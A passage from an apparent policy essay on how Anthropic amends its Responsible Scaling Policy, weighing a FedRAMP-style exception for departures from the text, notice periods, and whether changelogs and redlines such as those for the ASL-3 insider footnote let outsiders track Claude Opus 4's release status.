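An exception modeled on FedRAMP's approach to repairs would let a developer depart from the text immediately if following it would make a model less safe, as long as the developer recorded the departure and submitted it for review by a fixed date. This exception would not have covered the insider footnote, because Anthropic argued that protection against those insiders was unnecessary at ASL-3, not that it made Claude less safe.

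Waiting to change a rule that is merely wasteful would also prolong the waste. When Anthropic replaced its three-month testing deadline in 2024, for example, a month's notice would have meant at most one more month of rushed tests. This drawback is modest, and developers could reduce it by reviewing their levels between model launches.

The benefits might be modest too, because RSP 2.2 already had a version number, a changelog and a redline. Greenblatt compared the two footnotes and criticised Anthropic's reasons within nine days, which would have been much harder without these records. In April 2026 Anthropic also promised to log all further changes on its update page and in the policy itself.

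But those documents help only people who open them, and few people have a reason to when the announcement gives the level only as "ASL-3". The documents also describe how the rule changed and why, but not Anthropic's position under the old rule. Someone who read the whole redline on 22 May would still not have known whether Claude Opus 4 could have been released under the footnote in force on 13 May.
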